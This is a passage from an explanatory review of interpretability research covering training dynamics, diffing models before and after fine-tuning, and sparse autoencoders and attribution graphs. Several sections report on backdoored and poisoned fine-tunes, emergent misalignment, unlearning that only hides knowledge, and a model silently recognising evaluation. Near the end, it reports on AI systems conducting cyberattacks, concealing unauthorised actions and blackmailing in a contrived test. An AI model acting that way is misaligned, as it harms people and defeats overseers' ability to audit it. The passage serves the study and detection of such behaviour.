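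Ge and colleagues also traced how the smaller model handles sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of phrases like "near the desk". Three different features successively made the largest contribution during training, so the mechanism kept changing while the task stayed the same. Switching off a few tens of features was enough to disrupt the task. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) suggests that Pythia models continue to depend on features that appear early, but describes its evidence as correlational.

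A different approach uses the weights alone. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the readout, the final matrix that converts the last layer's numbers into a score for each token. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. In the smallest model, by around the end of this period, a simple classifier could tell from a token's row of weights whether the token belonged to a category such as animals. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came at a similar stage, but it wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

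The study also showed that a model can learn something before its outputs reflect it. At step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the 6.9-billion-parameter model's last layer whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between verbs such as "is" and "are" at about chance. The information was in the last layer, but the readout couldn't yet use it. He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed the gap sooner and made little difference to the final loss. They ran each setting only once, but changing the readout's speed and seeing the timing shift is stronger evidence that the readout caused the delay than watching a single run.

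### Does knowing every step explain the learning?

Stein and Raidl argue that learning can stay opaque even to someone with full access to it. They compare training to complex systems in nature, such as the weather, and point to three properties:

- Sensitivity to the start: a small change in how developers choose the initial weights can decide whether training succeeds at all.
- Feedback: every weight's update depends on the other weights, which its own change then affects.
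- Sensitivity to data: both the content and the order of the examples change what the network learns.

The formula 4x(1 − x) illustrates the first property. Replacing x with 4x(1 − x) ten times turns 0.51 into 0.53, but it turns 0.52 into 0.996. Anyone can check every step, but the only practical way to find the result is to do the calculation. For sensitivity to data, Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which researchers altered a single training image too slightly for people to notice. The retrained network changed its prediction on 16 of 30 test images.

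In their view, the missing element is pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate the general character of the result without running the full calculation. They conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing these three properties would change how networks learn.

This is a good argument against treating a complete training log as an explanation, but it doesn't show that explanations are out of reach. The exact path of the weights can be unpredictable while broader patterns are regular, just as nobody can forecast London's weather on a particular day next July but it can be expected to be warmer than in January. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest studying training at a coarser level. Aoyama and colleagues can use their equation to predict when induction heads will form without running the training, which is the kind of understanding Stein and Raidl ask for.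 Hoogland and colleagues also found the same stages when they changed the starting weights. Even one of Stein and Raidl's examples of sensitivity to the starting weights is less mysterious than it sounds, because the researchers who introduced the more successful way of choosing those weights in 2015 derived it by calculating how signals grow or shrink from layer to layer.

But the successful predictions are about when a known mechanism will appear or what happens in very small networks. Nobody has used these methods to list in advance what a large new model will learn.

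Researchers can understand a finished network without understanding how training produced it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) points out that, in modular addition, they understand the final algorithm better than the training that led to it. The bank could therefore explain its assistant's answers without knowing how the assistant learned to give them, if someone can work out what the finished weights do.

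## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An operator with no record of a model's original training can still compare the versions from before and after fine-tuning. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its assistant on its mortgage documents. Before staff start using the new version, someone should find out what else changed.

Researchers call this model diffing. Anthropic compares it to the diff tools that programmers use when approving an update, which let them review the 50 lines that changed instead of all one million. After finding the changes in a network, researchers must also work out what they mean, because people can't read its weights like lines of code.

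### From answers to weights

The simplest method is to give both versions the same questions and compare the answers. Because software picks tokens partly at random, two answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Feeding both versions the same existing text and comparing the probabilities they give each token, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, avoids this problem. Either method covers only the situations tested and can miss a rare fault.

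The bank can also subtract the old weights from the new ones. This is meaningful because fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so the 500th neuron in a layer of the new version developed from the 500th neuron in the old one. Subtracting would mean little for two networks trained separately, because their neurons would be in different orders. The differences show which layers changed most, but there are billions of them, mostly small, and they don't show what the changes do.

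The weight changes from fine-tuning often have a simpler structure. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter. For each weight matrix it adapts, the adapter stores a few pairs, each with a column and a row of numbers. Multiplying each column by its row gives a matrix the same size as the original, and the software adds these matrices to the original. The number of pairs is the adapter's rank.

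A rank-1 adapter is the product of a column and a row. If the column is (2, 1) and the row is (1, −1), the product is a matrix with rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). For the input (3, 1), the row gives 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2, so the output changes by 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2). For the input (2, 2), the row gives zero and the output stays the same. The row therefore determines which inputs trigger the change, and the column determines what the change adds. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter needs 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

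If the bank fine-tunes all the weights instead of using an adapter, a standard technique called singular value decomposition can still split the difference into such pairs and sort them by size. This gives the bank a short list of the directions in which the model changed most, but it still has to find out what they mean.

### Small changes with large effects

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance, as we saw when a change of 0.004 in one coefficient reversed 40% of the bank's loan decisions. A more serious example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, can start behaving badly on unrelated subjects.

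A single rank-1 adapter can be enough. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which examines how robust the effect is, applies this setup from earlier work to a model with 14 billion parameters. An adapter with 10,000 numbers would have one number for every 1.4 million parameters in that model. Larger adapters are also quick to train. The rank-32 adapters in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) took 20 to 75 minutes each on a single graphics chip.

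These adapters have few parameters, but they can still make a large change to the affected matrix, because the rank-1 setup also uses a large scaling factor. So an operator who knows only that the fine-tuning was brief and involved few parameters can't conclude that the model's behaviour barely changed.

The amount of bad training data can also be a poor guide to its effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating in programming tasks, each with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When they added clean examples with a normal prompt, so that only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16%.

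Their explanation is that the clean examples taught the model to associate the bad behaviour with the special prompt. The rate of bad behaviour under a normal prompt didn't change, so an operator who compared the two versions only with normal prompts would have missed the effect.

### Differences in activations on the same text

Fine-tuning can leave traces in a model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the training. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces as follows:

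1. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original version's activations from the fine-tuned version's for each of the first five tokens, and averaged the differences over all the texts.
3. They inserted each average difference into a prompt designed to make the model output the tokens it stands for.
4. They also added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests, which exaggerated whatever the difference represented.

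One of the models expressed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. For this model, the third step produced tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the fourth step, the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the model's response included a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested the method on 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been fine-tuned to treat false claims as true, six on harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, and six to give hints about a secret word. The last was the cat-loving model. GPT-5 acted as an auditor and tried to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. A second language model, which had the correct answer, graded the auditor from 1 to 5.

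| What the auditor had | Prompts it could send to both versions | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Access to the activation differences clearly helped the auditor more than extra questions did. But a grade of 2 required only a rough idea of the purpose. For a model trained on false baking advice, the auditor could earn a 2 by naming cakes as the topic, without finding any of the false facts. The auditor reached a grade of 4 for fewer than a third of the models.

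The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and set it to its value in the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they examined, and the loss on ordinary text fell in two of them. The third had changed so much that they couldn't isolate the effect.

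This also means a more varied training set can hide the traces. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data, the auditors no longer averaged a grade above 2 in any setting, though the mixing also made one of the models learn the false facts less well. Training a model to be a general chatbot left few or no detectable traces. The bank might therefore recognise a model trained only on mortgage documents, but have much less success with one trained on a broad mixture.

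### One dictionary for both versions

An average difference can blur many separate changes together. A crosscoder, the tool that researchers used to follow features through Pythia's checkpoints, tries to separate them by learning one dictionary of features for both versions. The activation of feature j on a text x, written f_j(x), is the same for both. But each feature has two lists of numbers, d_j^base and d_j^chat, which describe what it contributes to each version's activations. The crosscoder approximates the two sets of activations as follows, leaving out constant terms:

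base activations ≈ Σ f_j(x) × d_j^base

chat activations ≈ Σ f_j(x) × d_j^chat

Its original training objective is to minimise

(base error)² + (chat error)² + μ × Σ f_j(x) × (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of a list, calculated the same way as parameter distance, and μ sets how strongly the penalty favours using few features. If a feature's list has length 2 in the chat version and 0 in the base version, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature.

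Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this appearance is often false, for two reasons.

The penalty can erase a weak contribution. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the chat activations and 0.9 to the base activations, with f_j = 1 and μ = 2. For a contribution c, the crosscoder is trained to find the length d that minimises (c − d)² + 2d, which is c − 1, or zero if c is less than 1. The length is therefore 1 for the chat version and 0 for the base version, so the feature looks new even though the base version had it at nearly half the chat version's strength.

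The crosscoder can also split a shared feature in two. One feature with a length of 2 in both versions incurs a penalty of μ × (2 + 2). Two features that activate together, each with a length of 2 in only one version, incur the same total penalty, so the objective does not favor the shared feature. The split again makes fine-tuning look responsible for something the base version already had.

To detect both errors, the researchers used a method they call latent scaling, which measures how well a supposedly new feature can explain the base activations when it is rescaled freely. In the first example, the best scale is 0.9 for the base version and 2 for the chat version, a ratio of 0.45. A ratio near zero would mean the feature was specific to the chat version.

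They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. This rule does not push weak contributions to zero, and splitting a feature uses up two of the kept places instead of one.

They compared both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. The crosscoder trained with the original objective classified 3,176 features as existing only in the chat version, but most of them failed the latent-scaling test. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder classified as chat-only passed. These included features for refusing harmful requests, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

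To check whether the features matter, the researchers added them to the base version's activations, let the rest of the chat version finish the calculation, and measured how far the resulting predictions diverged from the real chat version's. Over the first few tokens of a reply, the half of the candidate features that looked most specific to the chat version reduced this divergence by 50%, while the other half reduced it by only 6%. Using every feature reduced it by 78% over those tokens and by 59% over whole replies, so the dictionary left out a good deal of what makes the chat version different.

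Even a better crosscoder can't show whether a feature is new or whether fine-tuning only changed when an old one is active. Other studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing abilities, so the second explanation is often plausible.

### Comparing neurons one by one

A crosscoder needs a lot of training before it can compare two models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead tried comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. The study came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program on 23 November and builds on *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), in which they argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

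Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the list that each layer passes to the next. To interpret a neuron, Shone and Dunlap looked at the texts that activate it most, an automatic description of those texts, and a readout from the J-lens, a tool that translates the neuron's output into words the model might say. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then picked neurons relevant to a task.

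They first tested the neurons on two practical tasks:

- Detection: the activations of selected neurons serve as a warning that a text is harmful. They generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
- Steering: adding a neuron's fixed list to the model's activations pushes its answers in a particular direction. This worked about as well as methods that need training.

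An operator with good labelled data would still choose a trained classifier for detection. Neurons are more useful when nobody has labelled any examples, for instance when the bank doesn't yet know what to look for.

Shone and Dunlap then compared base models with versions that researchers had fine-tuned to have backdoors (behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger), emergent misalignment or hidden preferences. Fine-tuning had reused the neurons' existing functions, so what an analyst knows about a neuron in the base model can help explain the new behaviour.

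The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gave details of their auditing experiment. It used 68 LoRA adapters, 63 of them from public sources. Ten were clean, and 58 had hidden behaviour such as belief in false facts or exploiting flaws in how someone scores the model. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing what the adapter's training had involved:

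| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
| --- | --- |
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it all three times, which is strong evidence that looking inside a model can reveal behaviour that testing misses.

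The neuron readings accounted for only part of the gain, though. Steering raised the score by 21 percentage points, and the readings added another 14. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, using descriptions of the training. The percentages cover only the 58 adapters with something to find, so they don't show how often the auditor would have reported finding something in a clean one.

Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Developers often use a multiple-choice test to check whether unlearning has worked. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models tested still assigned the highest probability to the correct answer on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove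 it.

*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a separate controlled study, which also found that a model can seem to have forgotten something on standard tests but still reveal it when researchers change the questions. Anyone comparing only the test scores would have concluded that the information had been successfully removed in these cases.

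### Changes that nobody planted

In most of these experiments, researchers trained a behaviour into a model and then checked whether an auditor could find it. They therefore knew what the auditor should find, but the task may have been too easy. Researchers usually train a model on one odd behaviour with thousands of similar examples, and this repetition produced such readable traces in the activations. The team that found those traces warns that these models may not be representative of models fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

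The Gemma comparison is more reassuring because Google trained the chat version for general use, not as a test for auditors. The crosscoder found meaningful features there, but the researchers had no list of the actual changes, so they couldn't count how many it missed.

Real audits have also found behaviour that nobody planted. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Auditors with this tool did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic then used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed these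 findings with independent methods. But the tool examines one version of a model at a time, so it doesn't by itself show which stage of training caused a behaviour.

Finding the cause is harder. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits that Google's Gemini had after training on example answers: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They compared this stage of Gemini's training with the same stage for Olmo, an open model. The date confusion and the blackmail came largely from the teacher model, which wrote the example answers.

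For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these two traits, but leaving the prompts out did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples, or which properties of the examples, pass the traits on. This comparison required changing the training data and repeating the training. The bank can do that with its own fine-tuning, but not with the training its supplier did before releasing the model.

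Developers increasingly need such explanations for real incidents. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators of these incidents know which behaviour they have to explain. The bank has a harder task with its new mortgage assistant, because it has to notice an unwanted change before the change causes trouble.

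## Breaking a network's activity into learned features and circuits

The bank's log holds 276,480 neuron activations for every token its assistant handles, too many for anyone to consider at once. To make sense of them, an analyst has to break the network into parts that people can understand separately. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the first of three steps, followed by describing what each part does and testing whether the description is right.

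Sharkey and colleagues' survey collects the views of researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than a dozen other organisations. They define understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Premise 4 requires much the same kind of understanding. They thought the field still had a long way to go towards most of its goals.

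### Why researchers stopped reading neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, and some have one clear function, such as neuron B in the kiosk network and the neurons in image networks that detect curves or dog heads. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. When that neuron is active, an analyst still doesn't know which of the four the model has detected, and attention heads present the same problem.

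The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean", and the network represents it as a direction in its activations, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement in very small networks.

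### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features: Korean text, citations and web requests. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- Korean: (1, 0)
- Citation: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Web request: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores several features at once by adding their directions. To read a feature back, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU.

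| Features present | Stored numbers | Readings for Korean, citation, web request | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Korean and citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes back perfectly, because ReLU sets the false negative values for the other two features to zero. Two features that occur together each come back at half strength, and three cancel out. Researchers call this interference. The first stored number is polysemantic, since all three features change it.

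The network could instead give Korean and citations a number each and ignore web requests. The better arrangement depends on how often the features occur. If each occurs independently in 5% of texts, the triangle has an average squared error of about 0.004. Ignoring web requests and always guessing their average gives an error of about 0.05, twelve times as large. If each feature occurs in half of the texts, the triangle's error is 0.56 and the other arrangement's is 0.25. Superposition therefore gives a lower error when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

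Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to store five features in two numbers. The network kept only the two most important features when features were often present, but arranged all five as a pentagon when they were sparse. They calculated each feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with every direction, including its own. For the triangle this is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three features together use exactly two dimensions.

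Larger spaces have room for many more directions that are nearly at right angles, so each pair interferes less. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that if a single linear map has to recover every combination of active features, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. A nonlinear map, like the one with ReLU above, can filter out small interference, but it also shrinks the true values.

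Elhage and colleagues knew which features their networks contained because they had invented the features themselves. They thought it was very unclear how far the results applied to real networks, where nobody has a list of the features.

Bricken and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by training language models without superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A model with a single on/off neuron shows why. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on for only one kind, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of 3/4 × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron switches on for two kinds, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours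 the polysemantic neuron. The remaining option was to take an ordinary network and separate its features afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that Barclays used in its monitor, attempts this separation. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save its activations at one layer and train the SAE on them, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. For each list of activations x, the SAE does two things:

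1. The encoder computes how active each feature is: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e), where W_e is a matrix of weights and b and b_e are lists of biases.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation f_i by that feature's direction d_i and adds the results to rebuild the activations: x̂ = b + Σ f_i × d_i.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly.

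The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. An SAE with the three directions above, no biases and λ = 0.1 can rebuild the activations (−1, 1.73) exactly using only the citation feature, at strength 2. It can also rebuild them with Korean at strength 1, citation at 3 and web request at 1, because the three directions cancel when added equally. The reconstruction error is the same for both, but the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

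As in the crosscoder, the penalty makes features look weaker than they are. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore dropped it and kept only the k most active features for each token (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). OpenAI used this method to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

The SAE finds directions but does not label them. To label a feature, researchers read texts that activate it strongly and weakly, and look at which output tokens it makes more likely. A language model can also write the label. To score a label, researchers have the model predict the feature's activations on new text using only that label. Labels can still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" scored highly because the scoring method gave too little weight to false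 alarms.

Even a good label only describes when the feature is active. SAEs also find some features in networks with random weights, so researchers need to check that the model uses the feature. They can ablate it by subtracting its contribution from the activations, or turn it up by fixing it at a high value, and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

### The 2023 result

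Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of different sizes on eight billion lists of activations and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently reached similar results at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

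One feature responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% when its activation was above 5. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so an analyst studying neurons would have missed the feature. A second model, trained from different random starting weights, had a very similar feature.

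The researchers chose the Arabic feature partly because it was easy to check. For a fairer comparison, one of them scored a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant the unit was quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant the scorer couldn't suggest what it represented. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In an automatic test, Anthropic's Claude used the labels to guess which tokens a unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

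This was convincing evidence that SAE features are easier to label than neurons, at least in a small model. But labelling the features doesn't yet explain how the model gets from a question to an answer.

### Linking features into circuits

A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out one computation. In 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which map such a circuit for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

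1. They train a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.
2. For the chosen prompt, they replace the MLP blocks with these features. They add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and keep the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model.
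3. They draw an arrow from each feature to the later features it affects. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection.
4. They remove the weaker nodes and arrows and group features with related meanings.
5. They change the features in the original model to see whether it behaves as the graph predicts.

Because attention is fixed and the features replace the neurons, each feature's input is a simple sum. If a feature for Dallas has an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature for Texas, it contributes 1.2 to the Texas feature's input. If other features contribute 0.5 and error nodes 0.3, the total is 2.0, and the Dallas feature accounts for 60% of it.

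In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then both activate features for saying "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model relies only partly on two-step reasoning.

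The researchers then tested the graph by suppressing the Dallas features. The Texas features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they replaced the Texas features with these on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step, because the swap should not produce California's capital if the model had simply memorised "Dallas, Austin".

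Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from that quarter, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. For example, when a model completes a repeated name, the graph shows that the name appeared earlier but leaves out the induction head that found it. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, the graph likewise leaves out how the model identified the correct option.

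Error nodes can also hide what triggered a response. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why a model refused a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. An operator would particularly want an explanation in a case like this.

### How much the features leave out

Researchers often evaluate an SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much the loss rises. Many report the "loss recovered", which compares this rise with the rise from setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the 4,096 features in the 2023 study recovered 79% of what the MLP block contributed, and OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2%.

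*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that such figures make SAEs look much better than they are. A reply to the post gives an example in which the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE has 3, and the model with its activations set to zero has 13. The SAE has then recovered (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 91% of the loss. But a loss of 3 is far worse than 2 for a language model, and the percentage looks high only because zeroing the activations destroys the model almost completely.

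Gao and colleagues agree that the measure is misleading. They prefer to measure the compute needed to train a model as good as the one with the SAE inserted. For GPT-4, this was 10% of the original training compute, so the same SAE that scored 98.2% had lost the improvement from the other 90%. Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs would score between 1% and 10%, and pointed out that tracing circuits requires inserting SAEs at several layers, which could make the loss worse.

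Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest one for an 18-layer model on prompts where the model was right but not very confident. Without error nodes, the transcoder's most likely next token matched the model's half of the time.

The features have to be understandable as well as reproduce the network's activations with little error. The original neurons reproduce the activations perfectly, but they are hard to understand. In *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI acknowledged that many of its features were still hard to interpret and that some activated in no clear pattern.

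### Features that split or vanish

Researchers have to choose how many features an SAE will have, and the choice changes what they find. When Bricken and colleagues used an SAE with 512 features, they found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They found three with 4,096 features and many more with 16,384. This division of one feature into several as the SAE gets larger is called feature splitting. They suggested that a small set of features might be a useful summary of a larger one, in which case the exact number would matter less.

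But splitting can remove the feature an analyst wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them. Features also became less general as the dictionary grew.

In a related problem called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. Suppose an SAE has one feature for American cities and another for New York. Activating both for a text about New York incurs two penalties. The SAE can avoid one by including the "American city" information in the New York feature. The general feature then covers American cities except New York, so an auditor who relied on it to find texts about American cities would miss those about New York.

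Some features, called dead features, never activate. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were in use. They reduced the share of dead features to 7% in their largest SAE. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, found that some of the extra features in a larger SAE carry information that the smaller one lacked, while others divide up information it already had. More features therefore capture more of the model, but an analyst can't treat their number as a count of the model's concepts.

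O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, attribute several of these problems to training SAEs on every kind of text, which uses up the features on common, generic patterns. They instead trained SAEs only on medical text. The bank could do the same with mortgage documents, but its SAEs would then be less reliable for understanding what the model does with other text.

Bushnaq doubts that any single dictionary can work. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit reads the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, and another reads the furriness direction to predict allergies. In a dictionary of animals, the allergy circuit has a thousand small connections, and in a dictionary of attributes, the elephant circuit has fifty. A dictionary containing both would count the activation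 twice, because the animals and the attributes each account for all of it.

A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units and the animals are only combinations of them. Bushnaq replied that an analyst who used only attributes would struggle to recognise the circuits that deal with elephants. He suggested finding the circuits first, by breaking up the weights, and then seeing which directions they use. His example is hypothetical, but it's a reason to think that better training alone may not fix SAEs.

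### Disappointing results on practical tasks

Imperfect features could still be useful, so researchers have compared SAEs with simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activations. On average across datasets, the SAE probes did worse in every setting tested. SAEs at first looked promising for other jobs, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but simple methods gave similar results.

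At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Linear probes on the raw activations did better and needed little compute, even though the unfamiliar prompts should have favoured SAEs, since a feature that captures the right concept ought to work on new text. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority in 2025. This was part of the shift Nanda described from ambitious reverse-engineering to narrower work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team called on more researchers to take the same approach.

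The evidence on steering is more mixed. The AxBench study found that simple methods steer models better than SAEs do, but *Methodological disaster zone* cites a later paper in which SAEs could outperform them.

### What defenders say

Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they call it reasonable to continue with more ambitious versions, as long as nobody takes this to mean that current SAEs are great. One good reason to continue is that SAE features, like single neurons, need no labelled examples, so they can suggest concepts that nobody thought to test. The comparisons with probes mostly involved known concepts, for which this advantage matters little.

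*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against the new standard itself, because if researchers have to beat methods that don't aim at understanding, the work that survives will be whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it explains anything. This is a fair warning for anyone trying to establish premise 4, since a probe can detect harmful prompts without showing how the model handles them. But a claim to understand a network should lead to a prediction others can check, and practical tasks are one way to check it.

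In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, stresses, like Belrose, that researchers have much better access to a network than biologists have to a living thing. He adds that biologists have still made great progress. He also argues that methods like SAEs can scale with computing power and that language models can do much of the tedious labelling. Ho guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time, so slow progress so far may be weak evidence of what is possible. He describes a network as "fully observable if we just knew how to look", so he accepts premise 2 and leaves premise 4 as a task for the future.

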